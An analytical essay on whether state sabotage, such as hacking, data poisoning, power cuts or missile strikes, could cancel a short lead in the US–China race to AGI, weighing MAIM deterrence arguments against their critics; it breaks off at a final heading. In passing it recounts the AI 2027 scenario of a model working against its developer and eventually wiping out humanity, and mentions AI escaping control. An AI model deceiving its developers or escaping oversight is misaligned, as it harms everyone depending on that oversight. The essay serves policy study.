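# Whether sabotage could delay the leading AI project long enough to change who gets to AGI first

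## What a lead is and what sabotage could do to it

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that can do roughly all the intellectual work that people do. Companies in the United States and China are trying to build it, and several forecasts put the leading project only a few months ahead of the next one. Governments on both sides may come to see the result as a matter of national survival, which would give them a reason to sabotage each other's projects by hacking them, damaging their cables or power supply, or, in the extreme case, firing missiles at their data centers. Whether such sabotage could change who gets to AGI first depends mostly on how far ahead the leader is and how long an attack can delay a project.

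In *AI 2027* (2025), a scenario by Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, a fictional US company called OpenBrain finds signs in the autumn of 2027 that its best model is working against it. Its Chinese rival, DeepCent, is just two months behind, so OpenBrain has only two months to spend on caution before it loses first place. In October a committee of company leaders and officials must choose between slowing down to make the AI safe and racing on. They know that slowing down gives up the lead unless the government can sabotage DeepCent or strike a treaty. The scenario has an ending for each choice. The AI eventually wipes out humanity if the committee races on, while DeepCent catches up by December if it slows down.

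The dates in the story are guesses, and they have since changed. In November 2025, the authors added a note explaining that 2027 was their single most likely year for AGI at publication, and that their median forecasts were somewhat later. The *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), from the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario, moved Kokotajlo's median for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028, and the group has shortened its forecasts again since. But who gets to AGI first depends less on the calendar year than on the number of months between the projects.

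### Measuring the race

A *lead* is the number of months since the leading project was where the pursuer (the project in second place) is today. If DeepCent finishes a model in October that is as good as the one OpenBrain had in August, OpenBrain leads by two months. Because this measures past progress, DeepCent may need more or less than two months to reach OpenBrain's October level.

A *delay* is how much later a project reaches a given level of capability because of an attack. If hackers corrupt a training run and a model due in March is ready only in May, the delay is two months. Delay can differ a lot from downtime. Shutting down a data center for three weeks may delay a project by only one week if the researchers can use other machines. A hidden bug causes no immediate downtime but can delay the project far longer. Dean (2025), in *Security Forecast*, a research supplement to the scenario,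 expects saboteurs to work covertly at first because a lasting bug could hamper a project for weeks or months.

Attacks can also slow a project without halting it. The *slowdown rate* is the share of a project's research speed lost to continuing sabotage. A project that loses a third of its speed for three months gets two months of work done, and so falls one month further behind a rival at full speed. Dean makes the same conversion, equating an extra month of lead within three months with a slowdown of roughly 33 percent. Part of the loss comes from defending against attacks. In *AI 2027*, DeepCent's engineers have to test a data set many times in case US hackers have poisoned it by slipping in corrupted examples that would spoil a model trained on them. *AI 2027* counts the time lost to such precautions as part of the slowdown, so the threat of attack alone can delay a project by months.

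Much of what a saboteur could damage is either hardware or a half-trained model. *Compute* is the processing power of the AI chips a project can use. In the scenario, in August 2027, OpenBrain has 20 percent of the world's AI compute and all of China has 10 percent, almost all of it used by DeepCent. A *checkpoint* is a saved copy of a model in training, from which the run can restart. OpenBrain has frozen copies of its model Agent-4 from one week back, two weeks back and so on. If an attacker wiped the current version, OpenBrain could restart from the newest intact copy and lose at most about a week of training. Poisoned data are harder to undo, because any copy saved after the poisoning may be faulty, and engineers first have to work out which copy is the last clean one.

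Algorithmic research finds better ways to turn compute into capability. Once AI systems do part of this research, a project's speed can be measured by its *progress multiplier*, which is how many times faster the research goes with AI help than with humans alone. At a multiplier of 1.5, a project does a week and a half of ordinary research in one week, including time spent waiting for experiments. *AI 2027* attributes about half of AI progress to algorithmic research and the other half to growth in compute. AI systems that do research don't make chips arrive any sooner, so a multiplier of 10 makes overall progress only about five times faster in the scenario.

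An *intelligence explosion* is the rapid acceleration that occurs when AI systems do the research that improves AI. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain's multiplier rises from 4 in March 2027 to 10 in June, 25 in August and about 50 in September, as each generation of models speeds up work on the next. During such a run, a lead can stay the same in months while becoming enormous in capability. Two months at a multiplier of 50 produce as much algorithmic research as 100 months at the human pace, or a little over eight years. *AI 2027* says in its summary that once AI does the research, a few months translate into a huge gap in capability.

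They also describe a limit to this. If ordinary science would run out of improvements after five to ten more years of work, a project with a multiplier of 100 would run out after 18 to 37 days. A leader that reached this limit would stop pulling away, and a pursuer that was still improving quickly could narrow the gap without sabotage. The value of a two-month lead, and of an attack that cancels it, therefore depends on the stage of the explosion.

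### Who attacks whom, and why

A pursuer can sabotage the leader to catch up or to stop it. To catch up, the pursuer only has to delay the leader by the length of its lead while continuing its own work. Stopping the leader is a much larger task, because the attacker has to keep it from its goal until it gives up or agrees to terms. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) is mainly about this second aim. It focuses on superintelligence, AI far better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, and proposes mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), in which rival states deter each other from bids for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage any project that makes one. If the deterrent works, no state has to carry out an attack.

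A leader can also sabotage the pursuer, to stay ahead or to gain time for safety work. OpenBrain's government tries this in February 2027, after Chinese spies steal a model, but the cyberattacks do no serious immediate damage. By then 40 percent of China's AI compute sits in one heavily guarded zone, whose operators have cut its network off from outside connections (an air gap). By October the motive has changed, because each month DeepCent lost would give OpenBrain a month to examine its suspect model without falling behind. People who want the leader to slow down therefore have a reason to want its rival sabotaged.

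Theft differs from sabotage because a pursuer that copies the leader's model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, advances without delaying the leader. A reply to critics of MAIM, posted beneath Wildeford and Delaney's essay *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, counts theft as arguably a form of the same attack because it narrows the gap between the two states. That is a fair point about the outcome, but theft and sabotage require different defenses. A guarded, isolated site that protects the weights may not help at all against someone who cuts its power.

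### The simplest test

Suppose the leader is L months ahead, both projects move at the same speed, and the leader would reach AGI in month A. The pursuer would then reach it in month A + L. If an attack completely stops the leader's progress for D months, the leader reaches AGI in month A + D, and its lead shrinks to L − D. So the stop cancels the lead only if D is at least L. If the lead is two months, a one-month stop leaves the leader one month ahead, a two-month stop produces a tie, and a three-month stop puts the pursuer one month ahead.

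If the leader attacks instead, delaying the pursuer by D months extends the lead from L to L + D months. The delay doesn't have to pass any threshold to be useful, since each week of delay adds a week to the lead. The extended lead also limits how long the leader can pause for safety and still finish first. With a two-month lead and a rival delayed by three months, the leader can pause for anything under five months. If both sides attack, the lead changes only by the difference between the two delays. A cyberwar that delays each project by four months leaves the lead unchanged, although AGI then arrives four months later for everyone.

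Four assumptions hold this arithmetic up, and each of them can fail.

The assumption of equal speed is the weakest, at least during an intelligence explosion. In August 2027, DeepCent's multiplier is 10 and OpenBrain's is 25. Counting algorithmic research alone, a pursuer at the lower rate would need five months to match what the leader did in two, so stopping the leader for two months would fall well short of letting the pursuer catch up.

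The test also leaves out everyone except the two projects. *AI 2027* places OpenBrain's other competitors three to nine months behind it, so a long enough stop could put a second American company in first place. A Chinese saboteur would then have changed who gets to AGI first but gained little from it. Sabotage by the leader has a similar limitation, because delaying DeepCent would not delay the leader's American competitors.

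Saboteurs can attack more than once, and victims can retaliate in kind, so assuming a single attack may miss delays that add up on each side over the race. But a method may work only once. In the scenario, China's hackers expect one real chance to steal OpenBrain's weights, because the company will notice and tighten its security. A saboteur who exploits a weakness in the same network could face the same problem.

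Finally, this calculation assumes that the victim does nothing until the D months are over. A real project would restart from a checkpoint, shift work to other sites and ask its government for help. In the scenario, the White House has a plan ready to take data centers from trailing US companies and give them to OpenBrain, which would raise the company's share of world compute from 20 to 50 percent. A leader with reserves of that size might progress faster after an attack than before it. Assuming a full stop is also a simplification, because by March 2027 OpenBrain has three huge data centers generating training data and two more updating the model, and losing any one of them would slow the project without halting it.

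### Where the views part

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that rivals can disable a leading project and will do so before it becomes dominant, so a short lead would not protect the leader. Wildeford and Delaney doubt that sabotage would stop a determined leader, because it could rebuild its sites, move training elsewhere and threaten retaliation. Dean expects the leader and its pursuer to attack each other, and expects the lead to grow because the leader's better AI hackers would do more harm than the pursuer's.

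These positions conflict less than they seem to, because they do not all measure success in the same way. In *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, a review of the debate over MAIM, Delaney (2025) counts Chinese attacks as effective only if they delay US development by at least six months. That is three times the lead in the October 2027 scene. An attack could delay OpenBrain by three months, put DeepCent in front, and still count as a failure by this standard. Delaney also argues that reaching superintelligence a week early does not by itself bring supremacy, which depends on the gap in capability. If so, cancelling a lead matters to the extent that the lead would otherwise have grown into a decisive advantage, and "who gets there first" is partly a proxy for who gains one.

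The sharpest disagreement over facts is about recovery. Wildeford and Delaney are surely right that an owner can rebuild a data center, but even a fairly quick recovery may be too slow to preserve a two-month lead. Delaney raises this as a counterpoint, saying that even a successful American defense would take time, effort and money, potentially enough for China to catch up. So it may be true both that sabotage cannot stop a leader and that it can cancel a short lead.

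Dean's forecast depends on whether being ahead in AI makes a country better at sabotage. A lead plausibly helps with hacking, because the stronger model finds more weaknesses in the other side's systems and repairs more in its own. It matters much less for physical attacks, such as firing a missile or sawing through a fiber-optic cable whose location is known.

Sabotage also depends on how much a state is willing to risk. Delaney ranks China's options by severity, from cyberattacks through covert damage to data centers, assassinations of researchers and missile strikes up to nuclear detonations high above the United States. Delaney judges that the likelihood of China using them falls steeply as severity rises. The actions that states are most willing to take probably also delay the victim least. A cyberattack might be enough for a pursuer that needs only two months, but a delay of a year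 may require actions that risk war.

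## The case that sabotage can cancel a short lead

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, March 2025) makes the fullest argument that a rival could stop a leading AI project and would try to. Hendrycks directs the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang was then chief executive of the data company Scale AI. They wrote it partly to oppose the idea of an American "Manhattan Project" for AI, which would pull far ahead of China, build superintelligence and then tell other countries what to do. In a podcast interview from the same month, *Dan Hendrycks on National Security in the Age of Superintelligent AI* (Frazier, Hendrycks and Patja, 2025), Hendrycks objects that the two countries are now so close that neither can count on a substantial lead.

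The three authors are mainly concerned with a rival stopping the leader altogether. A rival able to do that could presumably also delay the leader by two months, so their argument covers this easier task too.

### Why rivals would attack, and why they could

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang start from the claim that a large enough lead in AI would threaten the survival of every other state. Nuclear powers avoid attacking each other partly because a country hit by a first strike can still retaliate. Hendrycks told Frazier and colleagues that AI could remove this ability, for example by designing a good missile defense or by making the oceans "more transparent", so that one side could find the other's nuclear submarines. A superintelligence that escaped American control would also endanger China, so American promises of peaceful intent would do little to reassure Beijing.

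The argument also assumes that the targets are few and hard to hide. Training a leading model takes enormous data centers, and few exist. Hendrycks doubts that anyone could secretly build a trillion-dollar data center in the desert, because satellites would spot it and people would notice several hundred top researchers going missing. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that burying it would also be hard, because such buildings are very large and give off so much heat.

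On this view, attack is also easier than defense, since an attacker needs only one way in and the defender has to close all of them. Hendrycks gives the example of Slack, which AI companies use for internal messaging. A spy who found a single unknown flaw in it could read the messages of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI. Hendrycks adds that more than a tenth of the top researchers at these companies are Chinese nationals, whom Beijing could pressure through their families, though he doesn't claim that any of them are spies. The companies would lose much of their workforce if they dismissed these researchers or required security clearances for everyone. He thinks making a project secure against a superpower would take many years and would make it less competitive in the meantime.

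If good security slows research, a leader only two months ahead may have to choose between leaving its lead exposed and giving up part of it to protect the rest. But most of these examples are about spying. Reading a company's messages doesn't stop a training run, and the examples don't show that disabling a project is as easy as watching it. Hendrycks's best example of how to disable one is through its power supply. A data center stops if the plant that powers it stops, however well the company guards its own network.

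Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang conclude from these premises that rivals will sabotage a project that seems about to bring dominance, or at least threaten to. They think the world is already approaching this condition. Hendrycks compares it to the standoff over power grids, where he says China could take down part of the American grid but holds back because the US would probably do the same in return. He added that he was predicting how Chinese leaders would reason about AI once they took superintelligence seriously, not describing what they thought in March 2025.

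### The escalation ladder

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang order the possible attacks from mild to severe on an escalation ladder, a term from nuclear strategy. A state escalates only as far as it needs to.

The mildest option is espionage. Stealing plans and messages doesn't delay a rival, but it lets a state see how far the rival has got and which systems to attack. Without that information, a saboteur might strike too early or hit a site the project doesn't need.

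In covert sabotage, insiders or hackers tamper with the training data or the model weights so that the run finishes on schedule but produces a disappointing model. The attacker aims to delay the project while staying hidden and avoiding retaliation. The victim may wrongly blame its own researchers and spend further weeks looking for their mistake.

If this isn't enough, the state can turn to overt cyberattacks on the cooling systems of data centers or on nearby power plants. Such attacks halt work at once and show the leader that its rival is willing to act. Because a power plant may also serve a city, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want states to put data centers far from population centers, so that these attacks don't harm civilians.

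Physical strikes on data centers are among the most severe options. They are meant to destroy chips and buildings that the leader would then have to replace. Hendrycks told Frazier and colleagues that strikes would be "pretty needless", because cyberattacks on the power supply could achieve the same goal with less risk of war. The threat of strikes may still make milder attacks harder to ignore. States can also apply pressure unrelated to AI, and Delaney lists sanctions, export controls and proxy wars.

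Escalating gradually gives the leader time to reconsider. Delaney expects that China would begin with cyberattacks and small acts of sabotage, and that the US would learn from these where China's limits were before a larger conflict began. But a state that wants to catch up should escalate differently from one that wants to deter, because an attack that the victim never notices might gain the most time but can't persuade anyone to stop. Hendrycks and Khoja are right that the risk of sabotage can deter even when no one can prove who did it, but the leader has to know that sabotage took place.

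Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang don't estimate how long any of these attacks would delay a project. Hendrycks and Khoja come closest, writing that powerful states could block the supply of the best AI chips for months or years. That would not disable the chips a project already has, however. Delaney does not derive his six-month threshold from an estimate of the damage. The argument therefore depends less on how long any single outage lasts than on what a state can achieve with a series of them.

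### Why a long delay may not be necessary

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang worry most about an *intelligence recursion*, their term for the fully automated AI research behind an intelligence explosion. Hendrycks gives the example of a company with about 200 researchers that starts running 100,000 AI copies, each as good as a world-class researcher and 100 times as fast. On paper, that is 50,000 times as much research labor. He still supposes that superintelligence might follow "say a year later", so a rival would have time to react.

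A commenter on Wildeford and Delaney's essay, who refers to the paper's authors as "we", makes the same point, replying that a recursion "would likely take months" and that rivals could detect it and disrupt it by sabotage. Critics of MAIM have suggested that it could be over within days or weeks, but Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections range from months to years. Delaney sees a middle range between an intelligence explosion so fast that China may not notice in time and one so slow that the US may never gain a decisive advantage that would justify an attack. An explosion lasting months to years probably gives China both a reason and enough time to act.

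The length of the explosion matters because a state can attack repeatedly. Suppose that the leader needs W months of undisturbed work to reach superintelligence, and that continuing sabotage takes away a share s of its speed. It will then arrive after W/(1 − s) months. A pursuer that is L months behind and moves at the same speed arrives after W + L months. The two tie when

s = L/(W + L).

With Hendrycks's year, cancelling a two-month lead requires a slowdown rate of 2/14, or about 14 percent, which means losing a little over four days a month. A six-month lead requires a rate of a third, or ten days a month. Each outage in such a campaign can be much shorter than the lead.

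A faster intelligence explosion makes a lead much harder to cancel. If the leader needs only three months to finish, the attacker must cut its speed by 40 percent to cancel a two-month lead and by two-thirds to cancel a six-month one. If the leader needs only two weeks, canceling even the two-month lead requires an 80 percent cut. The calculation also assumes that the attacker keeps finding new ways in after the victim closes the old ones, and that the pursuer's own work continues at full speed, which retaliation could easily prevent.

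### What a threat can achieve

Hendrycks and colleagues think the threat of intervention alone could deter a project, so a state may not have to carry out the campaign. The leader would weigh continuing, and suffering attacks and perhaps a war, against agreeing with its rival that neither will start an intelligence recursion on its own. Hendrycks suggests the two countries could still compete in robotics, AI chips and drones. He leaves room for superintelligence much later, under an arrangement that shares the benefits or involves several countries.

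For this to work, the leader has to prefer a settlement to the risk of war. Wildeford and Delaney include that preference in their restatement of MAIM, although they doubt the threats would be credible. The attacker probably also has to offer something. Delaney expects the US would escalate if China sabotaged American AI while racing ahead with its own, and would be more open to a deal if China slowed down too.

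Even a leader that refuses to negotiate loses time to precautions, as DeepCent does in *AI 2027*. Hendrycks and Khoja expect protective measures to take resources away from research even at a project determined to build superintelligence. Delaney raises the possibility that China plants malicious code in an American training run, or just claims to have done so, and that the US might then be unable to trust its own model with military work. Engineers could spend weeks searching for a nonexistent flaw if a false claim were believable enough.

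Nobody knows how much time this would gain, and it would depend as much on the leader's temperament as on its technology. A frightened government might spend months inspecting a model, while one that believed its rival was about to overtake it might use the model without inspecting it.

### When a short lead becomes dangerous

Wildeford and Delaney dispute the first premise. They argue that China was only about six months behind in 2025, so the US might never get far enough ahead to dominate anyone. The writer of another comment beneath their essay partly agrees, saying that neither side would have much reason to attack if everyone could be confident that the gap in capability would stay small. But when progress speeds up, a small gap in time can become a large gap in capability, and the writer thinks states would probably act on a gap like that.

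The best argument that sabotage could cancel a short lead is that a rival would have a strong motive to attack just when a modest attack could be enough. In ordinary times, a rival two months behind could safely wait. At the start of an intelligence explosion, a two-month gap could decide whether the rival can still defend itself a year later, but the delay needed to draw level might still be quite short.

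Sabotage may be able to cancel a short lead only for a limited time, because once the leader's research is moving faster than the pursuer's, a stoppage as long as the lead is no longer enough for the pursuer to catch up. A state that plans to catch up through sabotage should therefore act early, before recursive self-improvement speeds up, but that is also when it will have the least evidence that recursive self-improvement has begun.

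### The second-place state's choice

Katzke and Futerman (2024) reach a similar conclusion in *The Manhattan Trap*, starting from the assumptions of people who want the US to race. These people assume that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and put their own survival first. If both assumptions are true, Katzke and Futerman argue, China and Russia would see an American project as a threat to their existence and might attack it before it was finished.

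Katzke and Futerman don't think an attacker would have to accept an all-out nuclear war. It might use hacking, conventional weapons, or possibly even small nuclear weapons, and expect the fighting to stay limited. If it believed such an attack could destroy enough infrastructure to remove the American lead, it might prefer the risk of escalation to the certainty of falling under American power. It would have to strike before superintelligence existed, since the argument assumes that nothing could deter the US afterward. They also cite a war game about an AI race in which the runners-up regularly ended up in direct military conflict. The game is weak evidence about what a government would do, because it reflects what its players found reasonable.

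Tighter security may not preserve the leader's advantage. Rivals may keep pace without attacking as long as their spies can steal the leader's research. Shutting the spies out removes that option and gives rivals more reason to attack. Tight security would probably also concentrate the project in fewer places, where a single attack could do more damage.

Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, discusses the same choice in *My Takeaways From AI 2027* (2025), which gives his own opinions and not the group's. He compares it to hearing that an enemy will have nuclear weapons next year when you have none. If everyone could see that America would reach superintelligence three months before China, he writes, China might have to choose whether to "lie down and die" or do something dramatic, perhaps striking American data centers. In the best case, he thinks, this would lead to a deal and a joint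 international project.

Alexander's three months are about as short as the leads in the scenario, so he doesn't think a state has to be years behind before it becomes desperate. But Katzke and Futerman point out that a rival might not attack if it still believes it can win, and a short lead makes that easier to believe. If China were only two or three months behind, it might work harder or steal the next model instead of attacking the data centers. A rival should be more tempted to strike as it loses hope of winning, but by then the lead may be too long for a brief delay to cancel.

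Delaney notes that Russia may have more reason than China to sabotage an American project, because Russia can't otherwise compete. If Russia delayed the US by three months and left China alone, China could take the lead without attacking anyone. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want deterrence to prevent any state from racing to dominance, but one state sabotaging one project might only change which state does so.

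### What the case depends on

The attacks have to work, and at the right time. According to *Refining MAIM* (2025), a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that favors an international halt to frontier AI development, this assumes that there is some level of AI progress that outsiders can detect and interrupt, and that interrupting it would prevent AI from becoming smarter than people. A state that just wants to cancel a lead needs only to interrupt the leader for long enough to catch up, while keeping its own project safe from retaliation.

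The lead also has to be short compared with the time left before superintelligence, and shorter still if the leader can bring in spare computing power after an attack.

Whether the leader has to stop depends on what the attacker wants. Delaney estimates about a 70 percent chance that China will come to expect near-total loss of power if the US alone develops superintelligence. If that happens, he sees about a 60 percent chance that Chinese attacks will delay American AI by at least six months, and if they do, a 60 percent chance that the US will back down. Multiplying the three gives a roughly 25 percent chance that MAIM describes what will happen. These are one researcher's judgments, and small changes to any of them would change the result considerably.

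But the US could lose its lead without backing down. If Delaney's definitions are taken literally, the first two numbers alone give a 42 percent chance of a delay of at least six months, which could put China in front. The leader's decision to stop matters for the larger aim of Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, which is to keep either country from reaching superintelligence alone. If only the US stopped, the attacks would have let China win the race, whereas a two-month lead would no longer matter much if both countries stopped.

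## The case that sabotage would not stop a determined leader

Critics of MAIM make two different claims. One is that no state will seriously attempt sabotage, because retaliation is too dangerous or the right moment to strike is too unclear. The other is that states will attempt it but achieve little, because the leader will repair the damage and carry on. Wildeford and Delaney make both claims in one short essay. Either would mean that sabotage doesn't stop a determined leader, but a two-month lead that would remain intact if nobody attacked could disappear if attacks slowed the leader down.

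Karl Mueller, a researcher at the American think tank RAND, points out in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) that the claims are also in tension with each other. A low chance of success deters an attacker only if attacking is expensive, Mueller writes, and some ways of attacking AI projects cost very little. So the weaker attacks that critics describe may also be the ones that states are most likely to try.

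### Whether anyone would attack

Wildeford and Delaney argue mainly that fear of retaliation would deter sabotage. The first Trump administration said in its 2018 nuclear posture review that the US might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with a nuclear strike. China would therefore risk nuclear war even by hacking an American project, and would risk it more by firing a missile at a data center. Its leaders might prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war.

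Mueller and two RAND colleagues, Iskander Rehman and Michael Mazarr, raised a related objection in a 2025 commentary, which Mazarr restates in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. They argued that neither country can hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons, so the threat to do so isn't credible. This is a good objection to the idea of disabling a whole country's AI industry, but it matters less to a pursuer who wants to delay one company by two months, because that might require hitting only a few targets.

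Hendrycks and Khoja reply that military hackers need little reason to prepare attacks on a rival's data centers, since preparing such attacks is their job even when tensions are low. They expect norms to follow strategic realities, and note that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930. They also observe that American generals have threatened nuclear retaliation for very destructive cyberattacks without saying exactly how destructive an attack would have to be, and that no rival seems to want to test that threshold.

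They offer this last example to show that vague threats can deter, but it supports Wildeford and Delaney at least as well. If fear of retaliation has kept rivals from taking down the American power grid, it might also keep them from cutting the power to an American data center. A rival that prepares an attack may still not launch it. On open attacks, the critics have the stronger argument.

Wildeford and Delaney have a weaker case on covert attacks. They argue that AI would make attacks hard to trace, and list this as one way MAIM falls short of nuclear deterrence. But a victim that can't identify the attacker can't easily retaliate, so the same difficulty makes sabotage more tempting. Kreps and colleagues, in the volume they edited, make this point about hacking, sabotage and assassination, which a state might be able to keep covert. Delaney, writing alone, accepts that cyberattacks, unlike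 missile strikes, are already normal.

In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) find it hard to imagine the US or China going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that looks harmless. They expect many policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until they see evidence of it. But they think a government might risk nuclear war, as the US did in the Cuban missile crisis, if it could see that its rival's AI was going through an intelligence explosion. They say only that it is unclear whether cyberattacks "would do the job".

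In *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI* (2025), Burdette and Demelash analyzed three scenarios for preventive military action and judged the probability of war to be low in absolute terms. They also found that a state would be more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent someone else's. If they are right, a pursuer has more reason to fear a military attack by the leader than the leader has to fear one by the pursuer. We can infer little from their finding about covert attacks on a training run.

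A pursuer may also see no need to attack. Mueller suggests that China might be content to let American companies reach AGI first, expecting to put the technology to better use. It would then want to copy American research, and sabotage would make that harder. James Fearon, in the same collection, argues that AGI won't make it possible to disarm a well-prepared nuclear power, so even a country that lost the race badly would be very hard to conquer. Mazarr adds that most reports on Chinese official thinking describe a gradual competition in which spreading AI through the economy matters as much as having the best model.

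Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most of the leading companies are planning for an intelligence recursion, and that a state can't base its security on the hope that they are wrong. Delaney notes that following closely may not work for China either, since it might lack the compute to compete even with a stolen model. These are reasonable arguments about what Chinese leaders ought to fear, but the leaders may not fear it. Mueller is right that leaders' beliefs about AI will influence this decision more than the actual state of the technology. On Mazarr's account, Beijing doesn't yet hold the beliefs that MAIM requires, though Hendrycks and Khoja predict that it will.

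### Recognizing the moment

Wildeford and Delaney point out that AI development has no event as unmistakable as a nuclear launch. A leader could add compute and enlarge its training runs a little at a time, a tactic known as salami slicing, without giving its rival a clear occasion to act. MIRI expects AI's help to AI researchers to grow just as smoothly. According to Rendall and colleagues, the early stages of an intelligence explosion are arguably already visible in coding agents' work at AI companies. If so, the explosion began without any single event that a government could have named in advance as its red line.

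Hendrycks and Khoja do name one line, the intelligence recursion itself. They also argue that deterrence doesn't need precise lines, and point out that laws against "unreasonable" conduct affect how people behave even though they don't define the term. Delaney gives a similar example from European air defense. No one has spelled out what a Russian jet would have to do before a NATO country shot it down, but Russia would probably be more aggressive if it knew NATO wouldn't respond.

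A vague threat can deter, but MIRI's objection that this line comes too late is harder to answer. A government that waits until AI research is fully automated has almost no margin for error. But an earlier line would be difficult to draw. Models improve broadly, so one that is better at programming is probably also better at AI research, and a ban on dangerous progress would also prohibit a lot of ordinary progress. Developers can't predict how good their next model will be at finding software flaws, and they can make a finished model considerably more capable with further training and new tools. A foreign government would have to track all of this from outside the companies building the models.

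MIRI also argues that the proposal is circular. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want states to use the threat of sabotage to obtain inspections, but without inspections a state may not know when to make the threat. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that transparency measures could help states commit to earlier red lines with wider safety margins. But those measures could help only once both sides had agreed to them, and until then MIRI has the better argument.

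Jason Ross Arnold focuses on detection in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), an essay in AI Frontiers, a magazine that Hendrycks edits. Spies and satellites can track chips, data centers and computing power, but Arnold thinks these may be poor guides to progress, which also comes from new algorithms, new model designs and more efficient use of data. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior American officials with R1, a model that had cost far less to develop than its American rivals.

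Such mistakes can go in either direction. In one of Arnold's examples, the US sees China stockpiling advanced chips, concludes that it is pulling ahead, and sabotages what turns out to be a national cloud computing service. In another, American spies miss a powerful new model design and China reaches superintelligence unopposed. A state that wanted to avoid sabotage could make such mistakes more likely by spreading false information that understated its progress.

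Hendrycks and Khoja accept most of this but say it is true of any race to superintelligence, with or without MAIM. They argue that poor visibility would plausibly push states toward early or mistaken attacks. Arnold agrees, because a state that fears missing the decisive moment may decide that attacking on poor evidence is safer than waiting for better. This argument is a bit thin as a defense of MAIM, which was supposed to make the race more stable, but it is quite a good answer to the claim that nobody will attack.

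Detection is also less of a problem for a pursuer that just wants to catch up. It only has to know that it is behind and which systems the leader depends on, without having to announce a red line or convince anyone that the leader has crossed it. Arnold believes that China currently has the easier task, since security at Western labs is lax, while Chinese companies are harder to infiltrate and work closely with their government. An American government trying to protect its lead might find it harder to choose targets.

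### Too early or too late

An early attack would hit a project that most people still regard as an ordinary business, so the attacker would risk a conflict over a danger it couldn't demonstrate. The leader would also have time to rebuild, improve its security and spread its work over more sites. If the attacker waited until the danger was obvious, the leader might already be close to finishing.

MIRI asks why states aren't already sabotaging each other's AI, beyond imposing export controls. They may not yet see the danger. Some covert sabotage may also have happened without becoming public, so the apparent lack of it is weak evidence either way.

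A late start makes the attacker's task harder, especially if the intelligence explosion is short. The difference is modest if the explosion would take a year, as Hendrycks supposes, and the attacker needs three months to notice it, agree on a response and get into the leader's systems. The leader would then be nine months from finishing when the sabotage began. If the two projects would otherwise move at the same speed, the attacker would have to slow the leader by 18 percent to cancel a two-month lead, compared with 14 percent if it had started at once. For a six-month lead, it would have to slow the leader by 40 percent instead of 33.

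If the explosion takes only four months, the same three-month wait leaves one month for sabotage. Cancelling a two-month lead then requires slowing the leader by 67 percent, instead of the 33 percent needed if sabotage started immediately. Cancelling a six-month lead requires a slowdown of 86 percent, close to a complete stop, instead of 60 percent. If the explosion takes three months or less, the leader finishes before the first attack. Mazarr thinks that a side that reached superintelligence without being hit could block any later attack.

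A trailing project might try one large attack near the end of the race instead of a sustained campaign. The attack would have to halt the leader for longer than its remaining lead, and by then the leader would have very capable AI to help with repairs.

A lot therefore depends on how quickly a recursion would unfold. MIRI considers it plausible that one could outrun any response, while Hendrycks and Khoja cite projections of months to years. Timing is probably the critics' best argument if MIRI is right, but a fairly minor one if Hendrycks and Khoja are.

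### What the leader could repair

Wildeford and Delaney expect a leader to rebuild data centers that an attacker destroys and to move training elsewhere in the meantime. They think training will depend less on any one site as companies learn to spread it over several. A sufficiently motivated government could also build hardened data centers underground.

MIRI argues that developers could plausibly notice software interference before a training run ended, because they measure the model's performance closely throughout, and could then go back to the last good checkpoint. Malicious code that destroys hardware rarely reaches all of its targets. MIRI's example is Stuxnet, a computer worm that wrecked centrifuges in Iran's uranium enrichment program but probably affected only 11 percent of those it could have. AI chips vary in design and belong to several operators, any of whom could switch off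 the power before the code spread further. MIRI concludes that such an attack would probably cause "only a slowdown".

If the lead is only a few months, however, slowing the leader may be enough to change who gets to AGI first. Suppose an attack destroyed 11 percent of the leader's chips, the leader couldn't replace them, and its research slowed in proportion. If it had a year of work left, it would finish about a month and a half late, which would use up most of a two-month lead but only a quarter of a six-month one. These assumptions favor the attacker, since a real project would probably buy or borrow more chips and drop its least useful experiments first.

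David Abecassis, who wrote the MIRI paper, also draws on two tabletop exercises about AI races, one of them based on *AI 2027*. Players representing the US and China often sabotaged each other in secret, but both sides kept making progress, only more slowly. Abecassis had not yet seen a game in which espionage, cyberwar or even missile strikes halted AI development. He admits that the sample is limited, and the outcomes depend partly on how much damage the organizers allow an attack to do. Still, the games fit the reasoning that mutual sabotage leaves the lead unchanged if it slows both sides equally.

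Hendrycks and Khoja respond that AI projects are vulnerable now and would take significant time and effort to protect. In the most extreme case, Delaney expects that a few high-altitude nuclear detonations would ruin enough electronics to set American AI back by years. But this would be an attack on the whole country, and it is hard to believe that a state would launch one over a two-month gap.

The critics have the stronger argument on whether sabotage can halt a leader. Hendrycks and Khoja show that attacks would cause substantial losses, but they don't show that a leader willing to accept those losses would have to stop. There is little disagreement that sabotage can delay a leader, since even MIRI's case against MAIM is that sabotage only delays.

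### What hardening would change

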